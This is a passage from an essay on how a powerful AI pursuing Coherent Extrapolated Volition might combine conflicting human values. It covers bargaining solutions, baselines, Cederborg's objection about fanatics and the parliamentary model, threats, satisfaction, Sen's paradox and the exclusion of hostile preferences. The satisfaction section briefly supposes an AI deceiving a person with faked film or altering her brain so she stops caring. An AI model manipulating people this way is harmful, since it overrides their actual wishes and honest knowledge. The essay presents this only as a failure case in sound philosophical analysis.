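3. The deal doesn't depend on the zero or the unit of anyone's utility scale.
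4. If some outcomes that the two people didn't choose become unavailable, their choice stays the same.

Only one rule meets all four. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the baselines, it picks the outcome with the largest value of

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

which economists call the Nash product. To see why, put both baselines at 0 and choose units so that the outcome with the largest product gives each person 1. Since gambles are allowed, no available outcome can give the two of them a total above 2. (If one did, mixing a small chance of it with the first outcome would raise the product.) Now imagine a larger set that contains every outcome with a total of 2 or less. The two people's positions in it are exactly alike, so by the first two conditions each gets 1. Going back to the real set only removes outcomes they didn't choose, so by the fourth condition they still get 1 each.

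With ten people, the AI multiplies ten gains. If everyone in groups X, Y and Z has a baseline of 0, it picks C, as it did with the power mean when the exponent was 0. B is the only option that comes close. Moving from C to B multiplies the gain of each of the eight people in X and Y by 7/6, which multiplies the product by about 3.4, but it halves the gain of each of the two people in Z, which divides the product by 4.

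That assumes the AI has to pick one of the four options. If it can also choose by lottery, the Nash product is highest with a 2/7 chance of A and a 5/7 chance of C, which gives expected utilities of about 71 for X, 60 for Y and about 29 for Z. Someone who objected to gambling with Z's future when the AI averaged utilities could object to this lottery as well.

The fourth condition is the most controversial. Suppose Ann and Ben have baselines of 0 and can choose 75 each, 100 for Ann alone, 100 for Ben alone, or a gamble among these. The Nash product is highest at 75 each. Then they discover a new outcome that gives Ann 100 and Ben 70. For any amount Ann gets, Ben can now get at least as much as before, but the Nash product is now highest at the new outcome, so Ben drops from 75 to 70.

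Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky (1975) thought Ben shouldn't lose from a discovery like this, so long as the most Ann could hope for hasn't changed. They replaced Nash's fourth condition with one that protects him. Under their rule, everyone gets the same fraction of the most they could hope for from any deal. Ann and Ben could each hope for 100, so they would agree on a gamble worth about 77 to each.

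In the table, the most anyone could hope for is 100 in X, 70 in Y and 45 in Z. No outcome gives all three groups the same fraction of these maximums, but the AI can look for the outcome whose smallest fraction is highest. The smallest fraction is 0 under A, 44% under B, 60% under C and 45% under D, so this rule also picks C. The rule is like maximin, but it compares fractions of what people could hope for instead of their utilities.

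### Where the baseline comes from

The agreement between the two rules is encouraging, but it depends on a baseline of 0 for everyone, which we simply assumed. Here is what the Nash product picks with other baselines:

| X without a deal | Y without a deal | Z without a deal | Outcome with the largest Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −100 | A |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | B |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | C |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | D |

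Each of the four outcomes is the Nash bargain for some baseline. In the first row, Z would suffer terribly without a deal, perhaps because X and Y would enslave them. Getting nothing is then a gain of 100 for Z, so A looks like a fair deal. In the last row, everyone would have 40 without a deal, and only D makes all ten better off. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is a little less sensitive to the baseline, since it still selects C in the second row, but it also needs one.

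In an ordinary negotiation, the baseline is what will happen if the parties can't agree. For a union and a company, that is a strike, and both have some idea what they would lose. Extrapolated people have no such baseline, because the AI only imagines their negotiation. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt discuss the same difficulty in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, where the parties are moral theories that one person partly believes. Nothing happens when two theories fail to agree, so whoever sets up the bargain has to choose the baseline, which they call the disagreement point. One candidate they consider is the random dictator, where the baseline is what each party could expect if a lottery picked one of them to decide everything.

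This is appealing for CEV because everyone has the same chance of winning the lottery, and nobody gets a better deal for having money or an army. For the ten people in the table, there is a 50% chance that someone in X wins and picks A, a 30% chance that someone in Y wins and picks B, and a 20% chance that someone in Z wins and picks D. Members of X therefore expect 80, members of Y 60 and members of Z 15.

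None of the four outcomes gives everybody that much, but some gambles do. The gamble with the largest Nash product has a 52.5% chance of A, a 15% chance of B and a 32.5% chance of C, which is worth 82.5 to X, 61.5 to Y and 16 to Z. Z does much worse than it did from a baseline of 0, because a lottery favors large groups whose members want the same thing, and Z is a small group.

### A parliament of delegates

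The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a bargaining procedure in 2009 for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. Adapted to CEV, it works like this:

1. Each person has one delegate, who knows what that person would want after extrapolation.
2. The delegates trade. One who cares little about some question can promise a vote on it in return for support on a question that matters more.
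3. While they trade, the delegates must act as if chance will settle the vote, so that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning.
4. The AI doesn't actually draw lots. It counts the votes, and the option with the most wins.

The third step is meant to protect minorities. Suppose ten delegates have to decide whether to ban hunting and whether to build cities by plan P or plan Q. Nine would each gain 1 if hunting stayed legal and 10 from plan P. The tenth would gain 20 from a ban and 1 from plan Q. If the majority were sure of winning, the nine would vote to keep hunting legal and for plan P, gain 11 each, and have no reason to negotiate with the tenth.

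If all ten think chance will decide, the nine expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9 each, and the tenth expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.1. If they instead all vote for plan P and a ban on hunting, the nine get 10 each and the tenth gets 20. The tenth in effect trades a small chance of getting plan Q for the ban. Everyone expects to be better off under this deal, and reaching it doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's.

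In Bostrom's parliamentary model, a party that cares a great deal about one decision can use much of its limited influence there. Yudkowsky therefore brings up the model when he reassures vegans on Arbital. A vegan might object that animals deserve protection anyway, and that it is unjust to make anyone give up votes on other decisions to secure it. Yudkowsky answers that other people may not find that unjust, and that programmers have no more reason to listen to the vegan than to somebody else.

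Arbital mentions the parliamentary model only briefly. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord worked it out at length in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), which describes several versions. In one version, the parliament votes separately on each decision and can end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A CEV parliament could avoid this by holding a single vote on what kind of AI should take over.

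### Cederborg's objection

Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals would be safe to give a powerful AI, found a serious flaw in this arrangement. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), he assumes that every delegate represents their person perfectly, so the flaw can't come from bad extrapolation. He imagines a small group of fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. They sincerely believe that heretics deserve it, as many people have believed that sinners deserve eternal torture in hell, so they aren't bluffing to get a better deal.

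The delegates must act as if chance will settle the vote, so the heretics' delegates have to treat every vote for hell as a real danger. They can remove that danger only by offering something the fanatics would prefer to a small chance of hell for everyone else.

Yudkowsky put numbers on this. Suppose the fanatics are 1% of the population, heaven is worth 1 to everyone else, getting nothing is worth 0, and the fanatics' hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If a random person decides, the other 99% expect

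0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is worse than nothing, so they gain by giving the fanatics the entire future in return for a promise of no hell.

Milder hatred also pays, though less. With the fanatics still at 1%, the most that everyone else would give up depends on how bad an outcome the fanatics want for them:

| Value to everyone else of what the 1% want | What everyone else expects without a deal | Most they would give up for safety |
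|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1% of heaven |
| −10 | 0.89 | 11% |
| −50 | 0.49 | 51% |
| −100 | −0.01 | all of it |

People who want everything for themselves can claim no more than a share proportional to their numbers, unless they also want others to suffer. Cederborg writes in a later post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), that the more harm such people want, the more power they get.

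A bargain can leave people with something worse than losing everything. If the AI could devise a hell worth −1,000,000, everyone else would face an expected value of about −9,999 without a deal, so they would vote for any certain punishment less bad than that. Cederborg's heretics likewise vote for a lesser but still horrific punishment, because it is the best their delegates can get for them under the rules.

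The fanatics have to want the deal too. Cederborg assumes they would trade a small chance of the worst punishment for a large chance of a lesser one, just as many people would prefer a sure thing to a long shot at something better. If their wishes were the exact reverse of everyone else's, no deal could help both sides. The AI would then decide by vote, and the fanatics would lose 99 to 1 because the heretics would all vote for heaven.

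The procedure is also strange, because the heretics give in to avoid a lottery that the AI was never going to hold. Telling the delegates this would remove the pretence, but Cederborg points out that it would also let any solid majority do whatever it liked. If 51% of people thought it would be "sort of nice" for the AI to hurt the other 49%, the AI would do it, even though the majority barely cared. In ordinary politics such a majority would hold back for fear of a civil war, but with a superintelligence on its side it would have nothing to fear. The pretend lottery gives minorities bargaining power because everyone has to take their wishes seriously, including the cruellest ones.

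Moral theories rarely cause this problem. Someone may half believe in utilitarianism and half in Kant's ethics, but neither theory calls for hurting the other's supporters. Among billions of people, though, some are bound to want to hurt others, so a procedure that can safely combine moral theories may be dangerous when used to combine people's values.

### Yudkowsky's concession and other replies

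In a note he added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agrees that the objection is "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline". He explains that the problem arises when resources that could do someone at most 1 unit of good could do them 100 units of harm. He also writes that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, though he thinks ordinary humans probably shouldn't try anyway.

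This is a large concession about the baseline, but not about CEV as a whole. The 2004 essay doesn't use a random dictator, and its coherence rules would let 99% of people block a hell they strongly opposed. Yudkowsky doesn't say which baseline he would use instead.

Other readers were less convinced. One, commenting on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, thought that true fanatics are too rare to matter much, and guessed that nobody would still want eternal torture for others after extrapolation. The reader also argued that suffering far outweighs happiness only in evolved minds, and that if an AI designed minds with an equal capacity for both, hell would be about as bad for them as heaven would be good.

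This last point is a strong reply to the most extreme version of the objection. If hell is worth −1 instead of −100, the fanatical 1% can claim at most 2% of the future. The objection is also weaker if fanatics are rarer. If only one person in a million were a fanatic, hell would have to be about a million times as bad as heaven is good before everyone else would give up everything. But both replies rely on guesses about what a superintelligence could do to people, and it might well find something a million times as bad. Cederborg adds that the advantage doesn't depend on religion, and that in any group the AI serves, the members most determined to hurt others get the extra influence.

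He also gives milder, more believable examples. Steve wants everyone else punished but will drop the demand in return for extra influence over distant galaxies, and the more hateful he is, the more he gets. Todd and Jeff both campaign for animals, but Todd wants to end the suffering, while Jeff wants people to have the right morals. When Jeff learns that some people would eat meat even after long reflection, he wants them punished. Jeff would have far more power in the parliament than Todd, though Arbital brought up the parliament to reassure people like Todd.

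In another of his examples, half of the heretics are willing to convert. The fanatics offer to spare that half if they convert and vote to punish the other half. Each convert's delegate should accept, because doing so removes the danger that the AI will torture that convert. The heretics who refuse to convert are then left without the converts' support.

Another reader objected that real negotiators compare a deal with what they could get by force, so a proposal has to offer powerful states more than they could gain by crushing their opponents. Cederborg replied that no government would now accept a parliament that rewards hatred, so the danger from this proposal has mostly passed. He is more worried about flaws that nobody has noticed yet. In *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis* (2024), he and Chi complain that no research project is dedicated to finding them. They have a point,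 since the parliament appeared on Arbital in 2016 and Yudkowsky didn't add his note until 2023.

### Other baselines

The random dictator still has supporters. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), the AI safety researcher davidad wants AI projects to come as close as possible to benefiting every citizen fairly. He proposes to collect specifications from everyone with a stake and look for the Nash bargain with a random dictator as the baseline. Cederborg has raised the objection with him, though his plan is less exposed to it than CEV would be, because it is for AI systems that carry out limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, and he would specify that they cause no catastrophe.

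Giving everyone an equal share of the world's resources, which they could then trade, may be no safer. If 99% of resources produce heaven, worth 0.99 to everyone else, and the fanatics use their 1% to hurt people with 100 times the effect, a loss of 1, the total is again −0.01. Equal shares protect people only if nobody may use their share against others. Even then, they favor people who want things they can enjoy privately over someone who wants all wild animals to be free from pain, since most of the animals will be on other people's shares.

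The status quo has the advantage of being real, but using it as the baseline favors whoever is already doing well. In the second row of the table of baselines, X and Y have 40 without a deal and Z has 10. The bargain then moves from C to B, which is better for X and Y but worse for Z. Bargaining from the status quo would lead to roughly what Britain did when it abolished slavery in its colonies in the 1830s, which was to compensate the slave-owners and not the slaves.

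A slightly different baseline is the future without a superintelligence. Somebody has to predict that future, and if it would be terrible for everyone, perhaps because of a war, even a grim deal would count as an improvement. But this baseline stops the fanatics from using the AI to threaten people with hell. Hell is worse for its victims than having no AI, so it can't be part of any deal that benefits everyone.

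Spiteful people still get more under this baseline. Suppose an AI can bake 20 cakes for ten people, and the baseline is no cakes. If all ten care only about their own cakes, maximizing the Nash product gives them two each. Now suppose one of them also loses as much from each cake that goes to someone else as he gains from one of his own. He then gets eleven cakes and the others get one each, because the AI compensates him for his dislike of other people's cakes. If he minded nine times as much, he would get 18.2 cakes and the others a fifth of a cake each.

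Cederborg argues that in a population of billions, some people will have demands they won't trade away for anything, so no possible action would leave everyone better off than the baseline. Two such people would be enough if each refused to accept any AI that left heretics unpunished, whatever else it offered, and everyone was a heretic to at least one of them. This seems right if a deal needs everyone's consent. The AI could require nearly everyone's consent instead, but then someone has to decide whose refusal doesn't count.

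Cederborg's own solution gives people control over what concerns them. The AI would ignore a preference about Steve unless it amounted to concern for Steve's wellbeing or Steve approved of the AI taking it into account. Everyone would have the same protection. The fanatics' wish to torture heretics would fail both tests, so their delegates would lose their leverage.

This approach favors people who mostly want to be left alone. It disadvantages people whose deepest wishes are about how others live, not all of whom are cruel. A mother may want her son to stay in the faith she raised him in. If her wish doesn't come from concern for his wellbeing and he doesn't approve of it, the AI would give it no weight. Many people would accept this in exchange for protection from fanatics, though excluding hostile preferences also has difficulties.

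Cederborg also argues, much more broadly, that Steve should oppose every version of CEV, because any AI that does what a group wants will adopt preferences about Steve that he can't meaningfully influence. This goes too far, because although Steve has almost no influence over what billions of other people want for him, most of them don't want him hurt. The parliament was dangerous because it multiplied the influence of the few who do, and another procedure might not do that.

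### Threats

Cederborg's fanatics want to cause harm for its own sake, whereas a blackmailer threatens harm only to get something. Extrapolated people might include both, and a rule for fair bargains shouldn't encourage blackmail.

Some bargaining rules encourage threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* is part of a series of LessWrong posts that connect the Nash solution with two rules for people who can pay each other money. The first, the Shapley value, imagines people joining a group one at a time and pays each person what they add, averaged over every order in which they could join. The second is the CoCo value, short for "cooperative-competitive". For two people, it starts by giving each half of the most they could earn together. If one could force a lead over the other, it then adds half of that lead to that person's share and subtracts the same amount from the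 other's.

Suppose Alice and Bob will earn $5 each, and Bob has a button that would cost Alice $100 and do nothing for him. The CoCo value first splits their combined $10 equally. If each tried only to finish ahead of the other, Bob would press the button and lead by $100, so the CoCo value then moves half that lead, $50, from Alice to Bob. He ends up with $55 and she loses $45. If the button would cost Alice $200, Bob would end up with $105, so he has an incentive to build a more harmful button.

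The series then proposes an alternative, the ROSE value. People take turns at the initiative instead of competing to get ahead, and each person's payoff is an average over the possible orders. Buttons that destroy other people's utility without affecting the presser's own make no difference to the result. Alice and Bob keep $5 each however powerful Bob's button is, so he has no reason to build one.

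The ROSE value doesn't stop every threat, and it protects better against blackmail than against hatred. If pressing the button would earn Bob $10, Alice has to pay him about $10 not to press it. This is much better than paying in proportion to the damage, and it may not count as giving in to a threat, since Bob is giving something up. But a sincere fanatic would also give something up by sparing the heretics. They would owe him compensation based on how much he values their suffering, which may be enormously, rather than on how much they would suffer.

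Its inventor also regards it as unfinished. He proved that it is the only suitable rule in a simple case where one person can act and the other can only pay, but he has not proved this for people in general. Some situations have several ROSE values, so people would have to bargain again over which to use. In the two-person case, each person does at least as well as they could expect from a random dictator. That same guarantee gave Cederborg's fanatics their power, so the rule may be safe only if something else has already ruled out hell.

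People who accept the need for a fair bargain may still disagree about which bargain is fair. Yudkowsky has suggested a way for two people to deal with this. Each starts with the split they consider fair, say 100 each, and is willing to accept less, but only if the other person also gets less than the fair amount. You might accept 98 if the other person gets 99, or 96 if they get 98. If your ideas of fairness are close, you will agree on a split between them, with a small loss to both of you. Neither of you can gain by adopting a more selfish idea of fairness, because the other will never let you have more than they think is fair.

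### Negotiating norms instead of outcomes

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that people should negotiate over norms rather than outcomes. In their view, an AI should not act on the sum of everyone's preferences but follow standards that suit its role in society, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant. Everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate and agree on the standards. Many different AI systems could then serve people with very different aims, under rules that benefit everyone and limit the harm people do to one another.

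People can often agree on norms more easily than on outcomes. A landlord and a tenant want different verdicts from a court, but both can want judges who don't take bribes. People can support the same norm for different reasons, so nobody has to add up their reasons or rank every possible future. A norm against helping one user torture another would probably win wide support, and it would keep fanatics from using the AI in the way Cederborg fears.

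But the people who negotiate the norms also need to know what happens if they fail to agree. With ordinary assistants, they usually do. A company that doesn't like the terms can build a different assistant, and a customer can use another one or none, so everybody has a tolerable baseline. CEV is a proposal for a single AI that could shape the whole future, so nobody could go elsewhere. Before they could bargain, the parties would have to agree on what each of them was entitled to without a deal.

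## What satisfaction means when values are incompatible

An outcome can have high utility for someone who never hears about it, but in ordinary speech "satisfied" often just means feeling content. The difference matters when values conflict, because an AI that can't give both sides what they want may still be able to make both feel that they got it.

### Four kinds of satisfaction

Suppose Ann has spent her life protecting an old forest, and other people want to build a hospital there. The AI could satisfy her in four senses:

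1. It could fulfil her preference by keeping the forest.
2. It could make her feel content.
3. It could bring about an outcome that she endorses, meaning that she approves of it when she knows what happened and why.
4. It could leave her with no reasonable complaint, because every alternative would give somebody else a stronger one.

Here is how these come apart, if we assume that the hospital would save many lives and couldn't stand anywhere else:

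| What the AI does | Preference fulfilled | Content | Endorses it | No reasonable complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the forest, but Ann believes a false rumour that it has gone | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fells the forest and shows Ann faked film of it | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fells the forest and alters Ann's brain so that she stops caring | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fells the forest after a fair vote, which Ann sadly accepts | No | No | Yes | Yes |
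| Fells the forest after a fair vote, which Ann never accepts | No | No | No | Yes |

Ann can't reasonably complain that the hospital got the land, but she can complain that the AI lied to her or tampered with her brain, since it could have built the hospital without doing either.

After the tampering, Ann would sincerely endorse what had happened, even if she learned everything about it. But her approval doesn't count, because the AI produced it. On Arbital, Yudkowsky rejects a plan with a similar flaw, in which the AI predicts what civilisation will think in a thousand years and acts on that. The AI would influence what people came to think, and even if it did nothing, they might by then have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while modifying their own brains.

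People can also come to want less without anyone tampering with their wishes. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying preferences isn't neutral, partly because it favours adaptive preferences, which people form by getting used to what they can have. A woman whose family never let girls study may have stopped wanting to. An AI that tried to minimise dissatisfaction could satisfy her with little and give more to a brother who expects more. Extrapolation would correct any false beliefs she has about studying, but if she knows all about it and still doesn't want it, it's not obvious why CEV would offer it to her.

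In Yudkowsky's story, Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky lists four things that went wrong: Fred was disappointed, he would later wish he had chosen box B, he had wanted the diamond rather than the box, and he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. Because all four occur together, the story doesn't show which kind of satisfaction matters. Suppose instead that box A holds a glass copy so good that Fred never finds out. He feels no disappointment or regret, but he still wanted a diamond and would still have chosen box B if he had known. CEV goes by what people would want with more knowledge, so the copy counts as a failure.

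Contentment has a smaller role. Yudkowsky denies that choosing pepperoni for a vegetarian would help them, even if it would taste best to them. But when someone's preferences among pizza toppings are circular, he would consider giving them the one they would enjoy most. It is reasonable to let enjoyment settle a choice that a person's wishes leave open, as long as it doesn't override those wishes.

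### Present people and their extrapolated selves

Even if the AI fulfils everyone's extrapolated wishes, the people who live with the result may hate it. Yudkowsky writes that something about the future "will horrify us", and that this is guaranteed because things will get better. He imagines showing America in 2000 to people from 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. On Arbital, he imagines ancient Greeks who build a CEV, look at its plans before switching it on, and are horrified that nobody will die gloriously in battle.

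An AI that tried to leave present people least dissatisfied would preserve many of their mistakes, while one that followed only their extrapolated selves could do things that nobody alive would accept. If the result horrified us, we couldn't tell from that whether CEV had worked, since a CEV that had gone badly wrong would horrify us too.

Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to Fred's present decision, because humans are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering. He gives an AI more freedom to override Fred. He sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that warns him his wish is dangerous but grants it after he angrily orders it to stop arguing. Under CEV, Fred's present decision carries some weight, but it can be overridden if his future self would be horrified by it. As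 people grow wiser, their decisions should come closer to their volitions, and Yudkowsky expects direct voting to take over.

Until then, the Last Judge would give the present some protection. The programmers would choose this person for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge would look at the planned future and could approve or stop it, but not redesign it.

Extrapolated people may also want things for their present selves that look sinister. A reader commenting on Arbital mentions the philosopher David Sobel's objection that a perfected version of you might find your actual life so inferior that it would recommend your death. The reader suggests giving the extrapolated self only knowledge and skills that you could acquire with enough time and resources. It would then regard you as misinformed rather than hopeless, and could tell you how to improve your life.

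The distress people feel now should probably count, because most people would still care about their present selves after extrapolation. If Ann would eventually want the hospital but would be heartbroken to lose the forest now, her extrapolated self might well want the AI to wait, or at least to explain.

### Which conflicts leave room for both sides

Abundance can settle conflicts over goods that people can divide, such as land, energy and computing power, if each extra unit matters less to people who already have plenty. Division doesn't work for wishes about the whole world. If one person wants no wild animal anywhere to feel pain and another wants nature left alone, giving each of them half the planet leaves both dissatisfied. The AI can sometimes find a compromise that satisfies both sides, because few wishes are exact opposites. Someone who values honesty and someone who enjoys trickery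 could both accept a ban on lying that made exceptions for card games and masked balls. But someone who values wild nature because nobody has interfered with it would not be satisfied by a ban on interference that made exceptions.

Wishes about other people's lives are harder still. Suppose a father wants his adult daughter to marry and she wants to stay single. A larger economy won't help, because both wishes are about her life. The AI could satisfy both by changing one person's mind, or it could make the father content by deceiving him.

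Other people hold values that forbid trade-offs. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value sacred if people refuse to weigh it against ordinary goods such as money. In an experiment he published with colleagues in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who could pay for an operation to save a child or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. They condemned him if he spent it on the other needs. They also thought less of him for saving the child if he had taken a long time to decide. But when he had to choose which of two children to save, they thought better of him for deliberating.

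Sacred values don't fit Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that people will accept a small enough risk of any loss in return for some possible gain. Suppose two peoples regard the same hill as holy, and neither would accept any chance of losing it in return for anything else. No finite number can represent how much the hill matters to them. If the AI treated it as infinitely valuable to both, giving it to one people would produce an infinite gain and an infinite loss, which have no meaningful sum.

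Extrapolation might remove some of this absolutism. Tetlock thinks that people often trade off sacred values in practice and avoid noticing that they do. Every hospital with a budget puts a limit on what it will spend to save a child, and people who knew all the consequences of their choices could hardly overlook this. They might then accept trade-offs they now find disgusting, although some would presumably still refuse.

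Even when people are willing to trade one value for another, there may be no correct exchange rate. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) infers that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. Anyone who constructs one has to pick the weights arbitrarily, switch between rankings from one situation to another, or leave something out. If Berlin is right, the AI would have trouble combining even one person's values.

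*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes someone committed to both compassion and honesty who doesn't know how much of one to give up for the other. Instead of choosing weights, they can examine their options in more detail. "Tell him the truth" could mean telling him bluntly today or gently tomorrow with his sister there, and one of these might be both kinder and more honest than what they had planned. Unless they are already certain that no such option exists, they have some chance of finding one. If they don't find one, they can follow *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* and check whether one option is best under all plausible weights. If none is, they may have to admit that they can't rank the options.

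### Sen's liberal paradox

Wishes about other people's lives cause a further problem, even when everyone's preferences are clear. Most people think that some decisions should be yours alone, such as whether you sleep on your back or your front, even if the majority would like you to choose differently. Sen (1970) showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that this freedom can conflict with giving people what they all prefer.

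His example concerns a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. A prude would like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it himself than let a libertine enjoy it. The libertine would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy even more the thought of the prude having to. We can give their preferences some illustrative utilities:

| Outcome | Prude | Libertine | Total |
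|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The prude reads it | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| The libertine reads it | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Sen's argument has three steps:

1. What the prude reads is his own business. He prefers reading nothing to reading the book, so it is better that nobody reads it than that he does.
2. What the libertine reads is his own business. He prefers reading the book to leaving it unread, so it is better that he reads it than that nobody does.
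3. Both men prefer the prude reading it to the libertine reading it, so it is better that the prude reads it.

Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* explains that these judgements form a cycle, so whichever outcome the AI picks, another is better by one of them. Sen proved that any rule that respects unanimous preferences and gives at least two people the final say over one personal matter each will produce such conflicts for some sets of preferences.

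The AI could escape the circle by ignoring personal freedom, as most of the rules for combining values do. Averaging, maximin and the Nash product with baselines of 0 all pick the outcome in which the prude reads the book. An AI that acted only on agreement would find that the two men agree only that it is better for the prude to read the book than for the libertine to read it.

This might be acceptable if they had made a deal. The libertine could promise not to read the book in return for the prude's promise to read it, and people are normally free to give up their rights in this way. But each would be tempted to cheat as soon as he was alone, so somebody would have to watch what they read. A superintelligence could do that easily, though many people would think the surveillance was worse than either man reading the book.

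Extrapolation might instead make people less interested in what others read. This would help with the prude and the libertine, but it would make freedom depend on other people's tastes. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds a version of Sen's paradox in the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which you are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with you at will. It argues that assuming away the preferences that cause the conflict is a less promising solution to this version. This seems right, because someone who is free only while others happen not to mind isn't free in Pettit's sense. CEV has the same weakness, since everyone's freedom would depend on what the AI thought humanity wanted.

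According to the science website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the paradox, a conflict between rights and unanimous preferences, can arise even when people understand the same events differently.

### A separate world for each person

Giving people separate worlds might avoid the trouble caused by their wishes about one another. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes that a superintelligence give each person a simulated universe and keep adjusting it to that person's extrapolated volition. People could live there as software, or robots could look after their bodies while they experienced the simulation. The other inhabitants could be characters with no inner experience. People could visit one another's universes or share one if they agreed on its values, and those sharing a universe could later "divorce".

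The AI would no longer need to find one future that suited everybody. The libertine could have all the novels he liked in his own universe, while the prude lived in one where nobody had written them. Yampolskiy adds that people could undo decisions they regretted, and that a fault in one universe's AI would harm only that universe.

He claims that the arrangement is strictly better for everyone who doesn't want other people's values to go unserved. This is too strong, because people who wish no one ill may still not get what they want. Someone who wants no animal to suffer could live in a universe full of happy animals, but her wish also covers animals in other universes, which might suffer. The father could have a simulated daughter who married, but he wanted his real daughter to marry.

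Yampolskiy also thinks it would probably be desirable for people to "forget" that they live in a simulation, so that they don't come to feel that nothing outside their own minds is real. Forgetting would make the father content in the way faked film made Ann content. He might have no complaint if he chose to forget, but it would not fulfil his wish. Yampolskiy lists the psychological effects of living in a "fake" world as a subject for further study.

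People with separate worlds would still have to make some decisions together. Another superintelligence would have to run the physical world, share out computing power and stop people from sabotaging one another's universes. Someone would also have to decide what people may create inside their own universes. Yampolskiy lets users be villains, which does little harm if their victims feel nothing. But some users might want victims who can feel, and in Yudkowsky's example the majority votes to let people do anything with their own computers.

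Yudkowsky doesn't rule out separate worlds as a final arrangement, but he refuses to start from individual volitions, because humanity could move from a collective procedure to private worlds but not back. He illustrates the danger with a six-month-old baby, whose genes and parents' minds contain the idea that it should grow into a human adult, but whose own mind does not. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's volition might turn it into a strange super-infant while its parents wept.

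Yudkowsky thinks this would be "following philosophy off a cliff", though he allows that a later civilisation might approve. He also suspects that much of human nature would disappear if people could never affect one another without consent. A committed libertarian could answer that his position lets the majority overrule the few who want to be left alone. Yudkowsky accepts that he may be wrong, and may even turn out to be one of those few. He replies that humanity can correct such a mistake if it starts with a collective procedure.

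### Whether some preferences should not count

If people remain in one world, the AI could still protect them from some of each other's wishes by ignoring those wishes. Harsanyi's theorem counts everyone's preferences, but he didn't think every preference should count. In his chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he first replaces people's actual preferences with the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. This is close to extrapolation. He then excludes antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

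His reason is that we take account of other people's preferences out of goodwill, and goodwill towards one person doesn't require us to help them hurt another. Someone who hates his neighbours still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality doesn't count. Excluding hostile preferences would remove the advantage that a random-dictator baseline gives to hostile minorities, if the AI could recognise them. Some fanatics sincerely believe that they want justice for sinners, so the AI would have to decide whether their motive was really hatred.

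The philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew the line differently in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), between personal preferences about what you get yourself and external preferences about what other people get. Suppose a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who never swim support the pool because they admire swimmers. Counting their wishes in effect counts the swimmers' wishes twice. Others support the pool because they think theatres are immoral, and counting their wishes makes theatregoers lose out because of other people's contempt.

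An AI that ignored external preferences could satisfy both people in Sen's example because, apart from their wishes about each other, the prude wants to avoid the book and the libertine wants to read it. But the AI would also ignore many admirable external preferences, such as people's wishes on behalf of animals. Those wishes are the only protection animals have under CEV, because animals have no volitions that count.

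### The selfish majority

Both ways of excluding preferences fail in what Arbital calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose the extrapolation works perfectly and finds that 90% of people would like a world where they could own and hurt artificial people. Their gain from living like emperors would outweigh even a strong objection from the other 10%, who include the AI's builders and sponsors.

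Harsanyi would exclude malicious preferences, but the owners have none if they simply don't care who suffers. Dworkin's rule makes things worse unless the artificial people count. The AI would count the owners' wishes because they want something for themselves, but it would ignore the minority's objection because it concerns what happens to others.

The usual reasons for deferring to humanity are also weak here. The builders want to be fair to the 90%, but they should be fair to the artificial people too. The 90% didn't support the project, so the builders wouldn't be betraying its supporters. And by the builders' own values, even on reflection, the majority isn't wiser than they are.

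Yudkowsky suggests a process with three stages:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone and works out what it would do. If extrapolated people worry about the check that comes next, it removes the worry, so that the check doesn't influence the result.
2. The AI separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions. They can approve or reject the result but not amend it. They must judge whether it is too horrible to allow, without considering whether they would like the fallback better. If they approve, the AI goes ahead.
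3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' welfare and volitions if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this fallback too. If they reject it, the AI shuts down safely.

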